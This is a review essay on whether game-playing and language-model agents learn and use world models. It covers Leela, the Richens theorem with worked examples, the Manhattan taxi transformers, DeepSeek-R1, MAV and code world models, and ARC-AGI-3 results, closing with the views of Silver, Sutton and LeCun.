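In thousands of puzzles, Leela's look-ahead works on a checkmate, but the network plays a different move. Finding a mechanism, and even showing that it affects the output, therefore doesn't let us predict behaviour unless we also know what competes with it and which influence is stronger. A wrong move is also poor evidence that a network can't work out the right one.

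Sandmann and colleagues made the network more predictable by identifying one of the competing influences, a preference for safety. They expected that weakening this preference would bring back many of the lost solutions, and it did. However, the network then failed some puzzles it had previously solved, and they still can't say exactly how it implements the preference.

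## Does general competence require a model of the world? (2018–2026)

Some networks, such as the Sokoban player and Leela's chess network, look ahead even though nobody programmed them to plan. Geffner (2018), in *Model-free, Model-based, and General Intelligence*, argues more broadly that any system needs a model of its environment to handle a wide range of goals. He divides AI programs into learners and solvers. A learner, such as DQN, uses data or experience to find a function that turns each input into an answer. A solver takes a model of a problem and computes the answer without training.

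Geffner compares DQN with IW(1), a planner that also plays Atari games. IW(1) searches possible futures in order of depth and drops any situation that contains nothing new. In one version, a situation is new if any of the console's 128 bytes of memory holds a value that byte has not held earlier in the search. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the search keeps at most 32,768 situations. Geffner reports that the two programs play about equally well. After long training, DQN chooses each move immediately. IW(1) needs no training but searches for about half a second before each move.

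The comparison slightly favors the solver, because IW(1) searched with the game's emulator and so had an exact model from the start. Geffner accepts that solvers need models and that models are hard to learn. He likens learners to the fast, intuitive side of human thinking and solvers to the slow, analytical side, and thinks general intelligence needs both. He cites AlphaZero as a good combination of the two.

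He also argued that networks could not imitate general solvers because their inputs have a fixed size. That limit now looks less firm, since researchers adjusted the Sokoban network and it then solved boards much larger than those it had trained on.

### A theorem about agents with many goals

Rodney Brooks argued in 1991 that the world is its own best model and that intelligent behaviour needs no internal copy of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues tried to settle the question with a proof in *General agents contain world models* (2025). They showed that if an agent can achieve a wide enough range of multi-step goals, an observer can compute an approximate model of its environment from the agent's policy alone.

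The theorem assumes an environment with a finite number of states and at least two actions. The probability P that a given action in a given state leads to a given next state never changes. The agent can see the state and can reach any state from any other. It receives a goal instead of rewards, and it chooses actions based on that goal and on what has happened so far.

The simplest goals are to reach a certain state or take a certain action now, at the next step or eventually. A longer goal is a sequence of these, and a goal can also include alternatives, such as repairing a machine or fetching an engineer. The *depth* of a goal, n, is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence.

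The agent doesn't have to be perfect. Its *regret* is how far it falls short of the best possible agent, and the theorem limits this with a failure rate δ:

P(agent achieves the goal) ≥ (1 − δ) × P(best possible agent achieves it)

With δ at 0.2, if the best possible agent would succeed half the time, this agent must succeed at least 40 per cent of the time. If the condition holds for all goals up to depth n, the observer can estimate every transition probability with an error of at most:

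|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

P̂ is the observer's estimate. The limit on the error shrinks as the agent fails less often or handles deeper goals.

### Finding one unknown probability

Suppose a push opens a sticky door 30 per cent of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. The door closes again afterwards, and the agent can always return to it. The agent starts somewhere else, and the observer gives it a goal with two alternatives:

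- push now, then open the door *at most* k times in ten later attempts
- wait now, then open the door *more than* k times in ten later attempts

The agent can't influence what a push does, so it should choose whichever alternative is more likely. Its first action reveals its choice. The observer repeats the question with larger values of k until the choice changes.

| k | Chance of at most k openings | Chance of more than k | Best first action |
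|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.8% | 97.2% | wait |
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | wait |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | wait |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | push |

The choice changes at k = 3, so the observer estimates the probability as 3/10, or 30 per cent. The estimate is exactly right by chance, because any probability between about 26 and 35 per cent would have produced the same choices. A goal with ten attempts has a depth of 21, with two parts for each attempt and one for the first action. At that depth, the theorem guarantees an error of at most 14.5 percentage points for a perfect agent. With 1,000 attempts, the limit falls to 1.4 points.

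An agent with a failure rate of 0.4 could choose either alternative at k = 2, because 38.3 per cent is just over 0.6 times 61.7 per cent. The observer might then see the change one row early and estimate 20 per cent. The agent also does not need to know much about rare events. If the door opened less than about 6.7 per cent of the time, even a perfect agent would push at k = 0, and the observer would estimate the probability as zero.

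### Agents that look one step ahead

Richens and colleagues prove that the result fails for agents that pursue only immediate goals. Suppose pushing and kicking are equally likely to open the door, and the agent's goal is to have it open at the next step. Always pushing is optimal whether the door opens 1 per cent of the time or 99 per cent. The agent needs to know only which action is best, so the probability can't be estimated from its choices.

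Deeper goals are different because they make the agent compare combinations of outcomes. In the sticky-door example, the agent had to judge whether three openings in ten was a lot or a little.

### Chance, hidden states and simpler goals

The original proof covers only agents that always make the same choice in the same circumstances. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends it to agents that choose partly at random, provided the failure rate is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tossed a coin between the two alternatives would succeed at least half as often as the best agent, but nothing could be learned from its choices. The estimates are less accurate than for agents that don't randomise.

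Cifuentes then extends the result to environments where the agent can't see the full state, but the goals still refer to the true states and have no time limit. Once the agent has made its first choice, it can therefore do as well as possible by moving at random, and it may achieve the goal without being able to tell. Under these conditions, the result seems to imply that an agent must know how its world works even if every state looks the same to it. Cifuentes points out that if goals referred to what the agent observes, an agent in such a world could be perfect without knowing any of the probabilities. A penalty for slow progress might also make the result false. The extension is therefore less informative about games with hidden information than it appears.

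The last extension needs a less general agent. The ten-attempt goal combines 1,024 alternatives, one for each possible order of successes and failures. Cifuentes shows that goals with only two alternatives are enough, such as opening the door once or failing to open it four times in a row. If the door has a 30 per cent chance of opening, one success is more likely than four failures in a row (24 per cent) but less likely than three (34 per cent). The agent's choices in those two comparisons show that the probability is between about 28 and 32 per cent.

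### What the theorem does not show

Richens and colleagues conclude that there is no "model-free path" to general agents. Their theorem rules out an agent that meets these demands while its policy contains too little information to work out how the environment behaves. It still allows model-free training, because it places no conditions on how the agent learned, so an agent trained only on rewards could meet the demands.

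The network also doesn't have to store that information as a model or plan with it, as Richens and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose an agent had an enormous table listing the right first action for every goal. An observer could compute the door's probability from the table, even though no entry contained a probability and the agent never predicted what a push would do. One compact model might be easier for a network of limited size to learn than so many separate answers, but the theorem doesn't prove that the network would learn one. Experiments like those on the Sokoban player can test whether it does.

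Their own experiment doesn't settle this either, because the agents they built had learned explicit models and planned with them. The environment had 20 states and 5 actions, and they recovered its transition probabilities from the agents' choices. For goals of depth 50, the average error fell from 15.7 percentage points for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience to 3.4 points for agents that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem didn't guarantee that the method would work, but it did. The experiment shows that an observer can recover a model an agent already has, but it didn't test whether a model-free agent would develop one.

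The theorem does not apply to a Go player because its only goal is to win, so offering it a choice between other goals would reveal nothing. A single game also violates the assumption that the agent can reach any state from any other, since it may be unable to return to an earlier position. A Go network could therefore be superhuman while knowing little about positions that good play never reaches. This is consistent with MuZero's model, which was most accurate for the agent's own style of play, and with Grimm and colleagues' work on value equivalence.

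The theorem is also limited to agents pursuing new goals in an unchanged environment. Richens and Everitt had proved in 2024 that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a model of cause and effect. Together, the two results imply that adapting to a changed environment requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals in the old one. The altered Pong, in which the opponent stopped following the ball, changed the environment but kept the same goal.

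Richens and colleagues hope safety researchers could use the method to extract a model from a capable agent and check the agent's plans. To use it, someone has to list the states in advance and query the agent about each transition. Even their small environment has 2,000 combinations of state, action and next state, and they leave a more scalable version to future work.

### Taxi routes through an impossible city

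Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, found that transformers could do their task well even though the maps implied by their answers made no sense. The researchers trained the transformers on routes through Manhattan, using a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each route consisted of an origin, a destination and a list of directions such as "north" and "east", and the transformers learned to predict the next direction.

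One network trained on 2.9 million shortest routes, another on 31 million routes that were shortest after random changes to the street lengths, and a third on 91 million random walks. The networks produced valid routes between new pairs of origins and destinations 96 to 99 per cent of the time. The first network found the true shortest route in 97 per cent of cases.

Vafa and colleagues argue that checking one step at a time is a poor test of whether a network has learned a model of the world. Suppose two players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, until every column is full. A program that ignores the board and picks columns at random can make an illegal move only once a column has filled up, so it will choose a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

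They therefore designed two tests that compare longer sequences. In the *compression* test, two different routes lead to the same intersection on the way to the same destination, so the network should allow exactly the same continuations after both. In the *distinction* test, the situations differ, and the network should recognise sequences of turns that are possible from one but not the other. They also tested the network with random detours that forced it off its chosen route. The table shows results for a 10 per cent chance of a detour at each turn.

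| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the current intersection | Compression | Distinction (share of differences found) | Valid routes with detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 100% | 91% | 10% | 20% | 8% |
| Shortest, altered street lengths | 100% | 92% | 5% | 24% | 3% |
| Random walks | 100% | 99% | 50% | 100% | 100% |

(The figures are rounded, and no network was perfect at choosing legal turns.)

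The networks trained on shortest routes could complete typical journeys but could rarely recover from an unexpected turn. A 1 per cent chance of a detour at each turn reduced the share of the first network's routes that were valid from 99 to 69 per cent.

The network trained on random walks is harder to judge. It handled detours well, producing valid routes 74 per cent of the time even when three-quarters of its turns were replaced, but it passed the compression test only half the time. When Vafa and colleagues drew the map implied by 6,400 of its routes, it contained streets that ran in impossible directions or had to pass over other streets. They then added random errors to correct routes at the network's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors can't explain the network's strange map.

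The compression test is strict because a pair of routes fails if the network allows even one continuation after the first route but not the second, or the reverse. A low score doesn't always mean that a network will fail in practice, and here the distinction test better predicted success with detours.

Vafa and colleagues found a similar pattern in the board game Othello. They tested two networks from earlier research that had learned to predict legal moves and had performed similarly on standard tests. The network trained on artificially generated games did well on both of the new tests and kept playing legally when forced to make unexpected moves, while the one trained on championship games did badly on both and failed immediately when forced to make such moves. Varied training seems to have helped in both Othello and Manhattan, although the random-walk network in Manhattan was also trained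 on far more routes than the others.

### Predicting orbits without learning gravity

Vafa and other researchers asked a related question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025). They trained a network to predict the paths of planets very accurately, then gave it a small amount of new data and looked at how it extrapolated. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should readily predict the force on a planet, which depends on the masses and the distance between them. Instead, its force predictions fitted a nonsensical law.

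Networks that did better on the test also did better when retrained for new tasks that depended on the same laws, so the test had some practical value. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) notes that even a transformer the size of GPT-2, an early language model, did not learn the law of gravity when trained on up to 20 billion pieces of data. It treats the reason as an open question. Its title refers to the difference between Kepler's laws, which describe the shape of the orbits, and Newton's, which explain them.

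### Why the results are compatible

The theorem applies only to agents that succeed at many multi-step goals, and the taxi networks did not meet that condition. Driving to one destination is a goal of depth 1, for which the theorem gives no useful limit on the error. The two networks trained on shortest routes also failed when detours took them off their usual paths. This fits the theorem, which implies that an agent whose choices reveal a badly wrong map must do badly at some goals.

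The orbit network had no goals, since it predicted positions and took no actions. A model can also predict accurately without representing the law that governs what it predicts. Richens and colleagues require only that a model give nearly correct probabilities for the next state. A network that had memorised the right probability for every transition would meet this standard without containing anything like Newton's law.

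### What counts as a world model

Much of the disagreement therefore comes from the term "world model". Zhu's *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous" and notes that researchers apply it to video generators, learned simulators and even policies. The studies above use at least four standards for what counts as a world model, and Zhu proposes a broader one.

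| What a world model has to do | Example of its use | How it applies to these networks |
|---|---|---|
| Represent the current state | many studies that use probes | all three taxi networks largely pass |
| Predict the next state after each action, with limited error | Richens and colleagues | any agent that meets the theorem's conditions passes |
| Allow exactly the sequences that the real rules allow | Vafa and colleagues | all three taxi networks fail; the Othello network trained on generated games comes close |
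| Represent the law behind the predictions | *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* | the orbit network fails |
| Capture some aspect of the environment that helps with understanding, prediction or decisions | Zhu | all of them pass |

Under Zhu's definition, almost any competent system has a world model, so the claim that general competence requires one is nearly trivial. The claim is more informative under Richens and colleagues' definition, which is close to the usual meaning of "model" in reinforcement learning. They proved that agents that can pursue many multi-step goals must have a model in this sense, but most game-playing systems that reached superhuman strength were trained for only one goal.

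## Language models as game players and planners (2024–2026)

A language model is a large network that has learned to predict the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in text written by people. It can attempt any game described to it, but for a long time language models played badly. In 2024 Schultz, Adamek and colleagues wrote in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* that general language models still struggled to play chess or even tic-tac-toe reliably. Since then researchers have trained language models to reason at length, connected them to search programs, and had them write a game's rules as code.

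### Rewards for whole answers

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is one of the clearest published accounts of how to train a reasoning model. To make the first version, R1-Zero, DeepSeek took a language model already trained on a large body of text and applied reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, mostly in mathematics, programming and logic. The model wrote 16 answers to each question, giving its reasoning before each answer. A program rewarded correct final answers and the placement of reasoning between the right markers, but it did not score the content of the reasoning.

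Training compares each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − average reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose 4 of the 16 answers are correct and get a reward of 1, the rest get 0, and all of them use the markers properly. The average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each correct answer gets an A of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Training makes every token in the correct answers more likely and every token in the wrong ones less likely. If all 16 are correct or all are wrong, the rewards are identical and the network learns nothing from the group. As in DeepNash, a penalty keeps the policy close to a reference copy, which DeepSeek replaced with the latest version of the policy every 400 steps.

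This method is model-free because it does not predict the consequences of writing one sentence instead of another. During training, R1-Zero's accuracy on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It reached 86.7 per cent when DeepSeek took the most common of several answers to each problem.

R1-Zero's answers also grew much longer and began to include checks of earlier steps and attempts at other approaches, although DeepSeek had not shown the network examples of this. In one answer, it squared both sides of an equation, reached a messy expression, wrote "Wait", and went back over its steps. The Sokoban player that walked in circles had likewise learned from rewards alone to give itself more time to compute.

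Trying an approach, evaluating it and dropping it is a kind of search, but unlike MCTS, it uses no tree or visit counts. The same network generates the steps, evaluates them and determines when to stop. R1-Zero also started with a great deal of human knowledge, whereas AlphaZero started with random weights.

People can read this reasoning, unlike the activations of a chess network. But R1-Zero often mixed languages in a single answer. For the later R1, DeepSeek added a reward for the share of words in the intended language, which slightly reduced performance. R1-Zero's training rewarded only the final answer and the format, so the written steps didn't have to be the ones that produced the answer.

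### One reward for 100,000 tokens

In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Eric Jang – Building AlphaGo from scratch* (2026), the robotics researcher Eric Jang, who built his own AlphaGo-style Go program, compared the training of reasoning models with AlphaGo's. A reasoning model may write more than 100,000 tokens and then receive one reward, which doesn't identify the tokens that mattered. Later versions of AlphaGo had a training target for every move, because the search usually found a better move than the network's first choice.

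Jang learned how much this matters when he used MCTS to choose moves but mistakenly trained the policy only on the winner's moves. His program improved until it won about half its games against KataGo, then stalled. Patel's study cards for the interview, also titled *Eric Jang*, explain why. If two equal players play 100 games of 300 moves, a truly better move decides perhaps one game, and chance decides the rest. That leaves one useful example among some 30,000 moves. Training on search results instead lets the policy learn from every position, whoever wins the game.

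Search has the advantage in this comparison only where it is reliable. KataGo learned from targets produced by search and still misjudged rings of stones. Reinforcement learning on whole answers can also make up for weak feedback by using many answers. R1-Zero trained on 512 answers at each of 10,400 steps, or about 5.3 million in all.

DeepSeek tried MCTS but could not make it work. Patel's cards give two reasons from the company's account. First, a Go player has at most 361 moves to choose from, while the next step in an argument could be almost anything. Second, it is much harder to train a value network to predict whether a partial proof will succeed than to evaluate a Go position. MCTS also relies on returning to the same move many times, and a language model rarely writes exactly the same next step twice.

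### Search outside and inside the network

Board games have neither obstacle, because the legal moves are few and strong programs can supply the values. Schultz and colleagues, mostly at Google DeepMind, trained a transformer with 2.7 billion weights, called MAV (multi-action-value), on text records of chess, Fischer random chess, Connect Four and Hex. MAV can list the legal moves in a position with an estimated chance of winning for each, and it can write out the position that results from a given move. One network therefore serves as policy, value function and model of the game.

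MAV's training was supervised, like that of Ruoss and colleagues' chess transformer. The values came from Stockfish for chess and from two other specialist programs for Connect Four and Hex. Schultz and colleagues also taught MAV to name Stockfish's preferred move, so that it could finish won games without the engine's help.

In *external search*, an ordinary program runs MCTS and gets all its information about the game from MAV. As with MuZero, no rules are available during the search. But MAV writes each predicted position as text, with one token per square, so a person can compare it with the true position. Doing the same with MuZero's latent states would require training a decoder.

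MAV sometimes writes a reply that the search program can't interpret. The program then gives that branch a value of minus infinity and never returns to it. This catches only replies in the wrong format. If MAV described the wrong position in the correct format, perhaps with a captured bishop still on the board, the search would continue from that position.

In *internal search*, the network does the whole search in a single long reply. Schultz and colleagues built search trees up to three moves deep, with two to five options at each point, and wrote them out as text. The network learned to produce such trees for new positions, work backwards through them by minimax, and choose a move. In one chess position, MAV without search chose a move to d6, while internal search found the only winning move, a capture on g6.

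| | External search | Internal search |
|---|---|---|
| What runs the search | a separate MCTS program | the network, in one reply |
| What predicts positions | MAV | the network |
| What a person can read | the tree, with positions as text | the tree, written out as text |
| Effect of more search | stronger play | steadily stronger play |

Schultz and colleagues tested the players against leading specialist engines for each game. They report that both kinds of search made the network considerably stronger, and that external search reached grandmaster level in chess while considering roughly 100 to 1,000 moves per decision, compared with the roughly 10,000 simulations they cite for AlphaZero. The network was trained on game records and engine scores, so these results don't show that a general language model could do the same by reading the rules.

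### Rules written as Python

Lehrach, Hennes and colleagues (2025), in *Code World Models for General Game Playing*, used a general language model to turn a description of a game's rules and some records of play into a Python program that simulates the game. MCTS uses the program to choose moves. The language model also writes a rough value function to guide the search and, for games with hidden information, a function that estimates what a player can't see.

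*Distilling Game Code World Model Generation into Lightweight Large Language Models* (2026) trains smaller language models for the same task and lists the functions such a program needs. The examples below use the card game with a hidden high or low card, described in the earlier discussion of bluffing.

| Function | What it returns | Example |
|---|---|---|
| apply_action | the state after an action | after a bet, the second player has to reply |
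| get_legal_actions | the moves allowed | the first player can check or bet |
| get_current_player | who moves next, or chance | chance deals the card, then the first player moves |
| get_rewards | the payoffs at the end | a high card wins two chips if the second player calls |
| get_observations | what each player sees | the second player sees the bet but not the card |
| resample_history | a full history that fits what a player knows | a high or low card, followed by a bet |

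Lehrach and colleagues compared this system with the language model Gemini 2.5 Pro choosing moves directly. They used ten games, half of them with hidden information, and invented four of them so that Gemini could not have read about them. Their system did at least as well as Gemini in nine of the ten. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* (2026) found the same advantage in tic-tac-toe and Connect Four.

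These comparisons show that a language model's knowledge of the rules can be more useful when a search algorithm uses it than when the model chooses moves itself. Because the opponent was a language model rather than a specialist program or a strong human, they don't show that the combination of model and search plays any of these games as well as a dedicated system would.

### Can people check a model written as code?

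Lehrach and colleagues cite verifiability as an advantage of their method. The program lists the legal moves, so if it is correct, the player never makes an illegal one. People can also read the program, run it on chosen positions, and change one rule to see what happens. By the tests in the opening section, it is much less opaque than a learned model like MuZero's.

The correctness condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Lehrach and colleagues accept a program once it predicts the right next states in randomly played games. *When a Verified World Model Still Loses* concludes that passing such a test does not mean a program is good enough to play with. The paper studies rules that seldom come up in random play, including in a game whose moves the language model could not simply recall.

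Suppose a game is drawn if the player to move has no legal move, but the code scores this as a loss for that player. If the rule applies to one random position in 1,000, a test of 1,000 positions has a 37 per cent chance of missing the error. Even if the test included one such position, the code would still score 99.9 per cent. But MCTS doesn't choose moves at random. When it is winning, it will aim for positions where the opponent can't move, because its model counts them as wins, and it will draw games it could have won. Ha and Schmidhuber saw the same exploitation of model errors with their fireballs, but here a person who knows the rules could find the faulty line of code and correct it.

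Checking the code also tests only the model of the game. The value function that the language model writes may still be poor, as KataGo's was for rings of stones.

Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning When We Can Read the World Model?*, removed the search as well. They gave OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent running on the language model GPT-6 Astra, the source code of an environment and asked it to write a program that acts well there. The agent could test the program and revise it. The finished program played without a language model. The tasks included small StarCraft battles, grid worlds and simulated vehicles.

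Zhang and colleagues report that these programs matched or beat standard reinforcement learning methods after far less experience, and that some tasks needed no trial and error. People could read the resulting policy as a set of rules. However, the method depends on access to the source code, which makes it planning with a given model. Many of the tasks are also well-known public benchmarks, so Astra's training data may have included solutions to them. Zhang and colleagues did find, though, that programs written with access to the source code did better than those written without it.

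### ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3 measures how well a system learns a game without being told the rules, which none of the tests above does. ARC Prize, a foundation that designs tests of general intelligence, released it in March 2026. The test consists of 135 small turn-based games, each with several levels. The player gets no instructions and has to find out what the controls do, what the goal is and how to reach it.

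ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* describes a study of 458 people not selected for skill at puzzles. Participants attempted about nine games each in a 90-minute session. ARC Prize's claim that humans can solve every game is therefore about people as a group, because hardly anyone could have tried them all.

The score depends on how many actions a player needs, including those spent exploring. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the test, gives this formula for each completed level:

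score = (actions in the human baseline / actions the AI system took)²

The maximum score is 115 per cent. ARC Prize sets the baseline using the middle of the range for people who finished the level. If the baseline is 10 actions, the scores are as follows.

| Actions the system took | Score for the level |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 10 | 100% |
| 5 | 115% (400% without the limit) |

Squaring gives very low scores to systems that succeed slowly. A system that finished every level with ten times as many actions as the baseline would score 1 per cent. In *momom2's Shortform*, the forum commenter momom2 argued that ARC Prize had chosen a measure that favours people, penalises anything slightly slower and hides any advantage over them. The commenter estimated from the published graphs that an average person would score between 40 and 80 per cent. This range is rough, but it is a better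 yardstick for the results below than 100 per cent.

### From below 1 per cent to 62.7

When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best language models scored below 1 per cent. Noqta (2026), a technology blog, lists Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro first with 0.37 per cent, while an April revision of the ARC-AGI-3 paper lists Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 first with 0.50 per cent. The best scores then rose quickly.

| Date in 2026 | System | Score on the standard harness |
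|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% (revised figure) |
| by July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% |

The Claude Opus 5 figure comes from ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), and the Astra figure comes from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

A *harness* is the software that passes the game's state to the language model and sends the model's chosen actions back. ARC Prize uses the same standard harness for every company's system. It lets the model keep notes during a game, but the model must decide what to write down. OpenAI objected that this harness badly handicapped GPT-5.6 Sol and, according to Noqta, proposed a score of 38.3 per cent instead of 7.8 per cent.

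ARC Prize now reports results with a second harness, the Provider Adapter, which uses the model provider's own tools for long conversations and carries the model's hidden reasoning over from one turn to the next. Astra scored 99.9 per cent with this harness.

| Reasoning effort set for Astra | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| high | 54.8% | 99.9% |
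| low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| none | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the Provider Adapter, the effort setting made little difference, and even Astra's weakest result was far above its best on the standard harness. This is most likely because Astra could work out the games in both cases but often lost track of its conclusions when it had to rely on notes. The standard figure is still the right one for comparing companies, because all their models are tested under the same conditions.

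Other people have reported high scores with their own harnesses. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Community Leaderboard* includes an agent that kept adjusting its weights from game to game and scored 63.1 per cent in May, two months before Claude Opus 5's result. But community scores are self-reported and come from games that anyone can study in advance, while official scores come from games that ARC Prize does not publish. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* claims an even higher score for Claude Opus 5 with the vendor's own software. That claim should be treated as advertising until somebody else confirms it.

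Astra also needed little experience. On the Provider Adapter at maximum effort, it took fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize found that a system that understands how a game works usually plays about as efficiently as a person, though it had expected AI systems to need many more actions than people even once they could finish the games. Astra had already learned from an enormous amount of text before it saw its first game, whereas Agent57, which needed billions of frames on Atari, started from nothing.

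A run can use few actions and still be expensive. Astra's 99.9 per cent run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize paid human participants roughly $13 per game attempted, plus $5 per game completed.

### Did any of them build a model?

Astra's notes on the standard harness contain something close to a model. ARC Prize reports that Astra made up a shorthand as it played to record where objects were, how they interacted and what to do next. In one game with extending arms, it wrote a plan as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2; shorten8 to1", where the first number in each step is the colour of an arm. Other notes matched each control to its coordinates on the screen. Claude Opus 5 had done something similar in July. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 turned tasks into algebra and worked out equations for reflections without being told to.

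Astra wrote down rules in its notes, but the notes don't show how far its moves depended on those rules. Bush and colleagues established how far the Sokoban player's moves depended on its stored routes by editing those routes. The same experiment would be much easier with Astra because its notes are ordinary text. Someone could change one rule and see whether the next moves changed to match. ARC Prize reports no such test.

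The evidence is clearest in a third set-up, a harness called PRO-LONG, which let Astra write and run code. Astra built separate tools for each game, including programs that read the board, simulated the game and searched for a solution. In a maze with guards, it began with a program for finding routes, added rules for combat, and then modelled the guards' patrols. Another program compared the predictions with what happened in the game. This is model-based planning in the full sense, because Astra inferred a model from its own experience, tested it and then used it to search for a solution.

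Smaller systems have used the same approach. ARC Prize (2026) gave its first milestone prize for open-source entries to a small language model that plays by writing and running Python. momom2 had predicted that the games would become easy once language models learned to build such tools for themselves.

Nobody outside OpenAI can say whether Astra did anything similar when it scored 99.9 per cent. The Provider Adapter preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't see, so the run with the highest score reveals the least about how Astra played. Astra solved the levels in so few moves that it seems to have known the rules, but the moves don't show in what form it stored them.

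The result is still a new kind of generality for this field. AlphaZero and DreamerV3 trained a separate network for each game, while Astra played all of these games with one network. ARC Prize calls the result a major milestone but does not claim that Astra has general intelligence. The games are small and predictable, have fixed goals, and were designed to need little outside knowledge.

### Silver and Sutton on experience

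David Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that learning from human data is reaching its limits. They expect agents to go further by acting over long periods, judging success by measurable effects in the world, and learning from what happens. Their main example is AlphaProof, a DeepMind system that began with about 100,000 human-written proofs and generated 100 million more by reinforcement learning.

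Silver and Sutton expect such agents to plan with world models that predict the results of the agents' actions. They also doubt that an agent should reason as people do, because it would inherit people's mistakes. An agent trained to imitate the thinking of 300 years ago, for example, would explain everything with Newton's mechanics. They acknowledge that AI systems could become harder to interpret if they think less like people.

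DeepSeek's results, which Silver and Sutton cite, support part of this argument. R1-Zero learned from rewards alone to check and revise its work. But its training started from a network already trained on human text. Without that, it would have answered at random and almost never earned a reward on a hard mathematics problem. Patel pressed this objection in a 2025 interview with Sutton, suggesting that imitation gives a learner a good starting point. Sutton replied that language models learn to predict what a person would say, not what will happen.

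The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support both sides. Astra succeeded by acting, observing what happened and revising its ideas, which is the kind of learning Silver and Sutton recommend. But it did so within single games, using abilities it had acquired beforehand, rather than through the long streams of experience they have in mind.

### LeCun on world models

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of convolutional networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks language models are the wrong foundation. In *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (2022), he proposed systems that learn to predict the world in an abstract form, leaving out unpredictable details, and that plan by searching for actions with good predicted results. His proposal is closer to MuZero than to a language model, although he wants to use as little reinforcement learning as possible.

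One of his arguments applies the calculation for compounding model error to text. If each token has a one in 1,000 chance of taking an answer off course, and the model never corrects a mistake, only about one in 22,000 answers of 10,000 tokens would stay on course. But reasoning models correct some of their mistakes. R1-Zero became more accurate as its answers grew longer, which would be very unlikely if the calculation described it.

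LeCun's other main argument is that predicting text doesn't teach a system how the world responds to its actions. Astra counts against a strong version of this claim, because it worked out how unfamiliar games responded and planned accordingly. But LeCun is mainly concerned with the physical world, and a narrower claim about that is harder to refute. Astra could describe these games exactly in a few lines of symbols or code, while a robot folding a shirt has no such description to write down.
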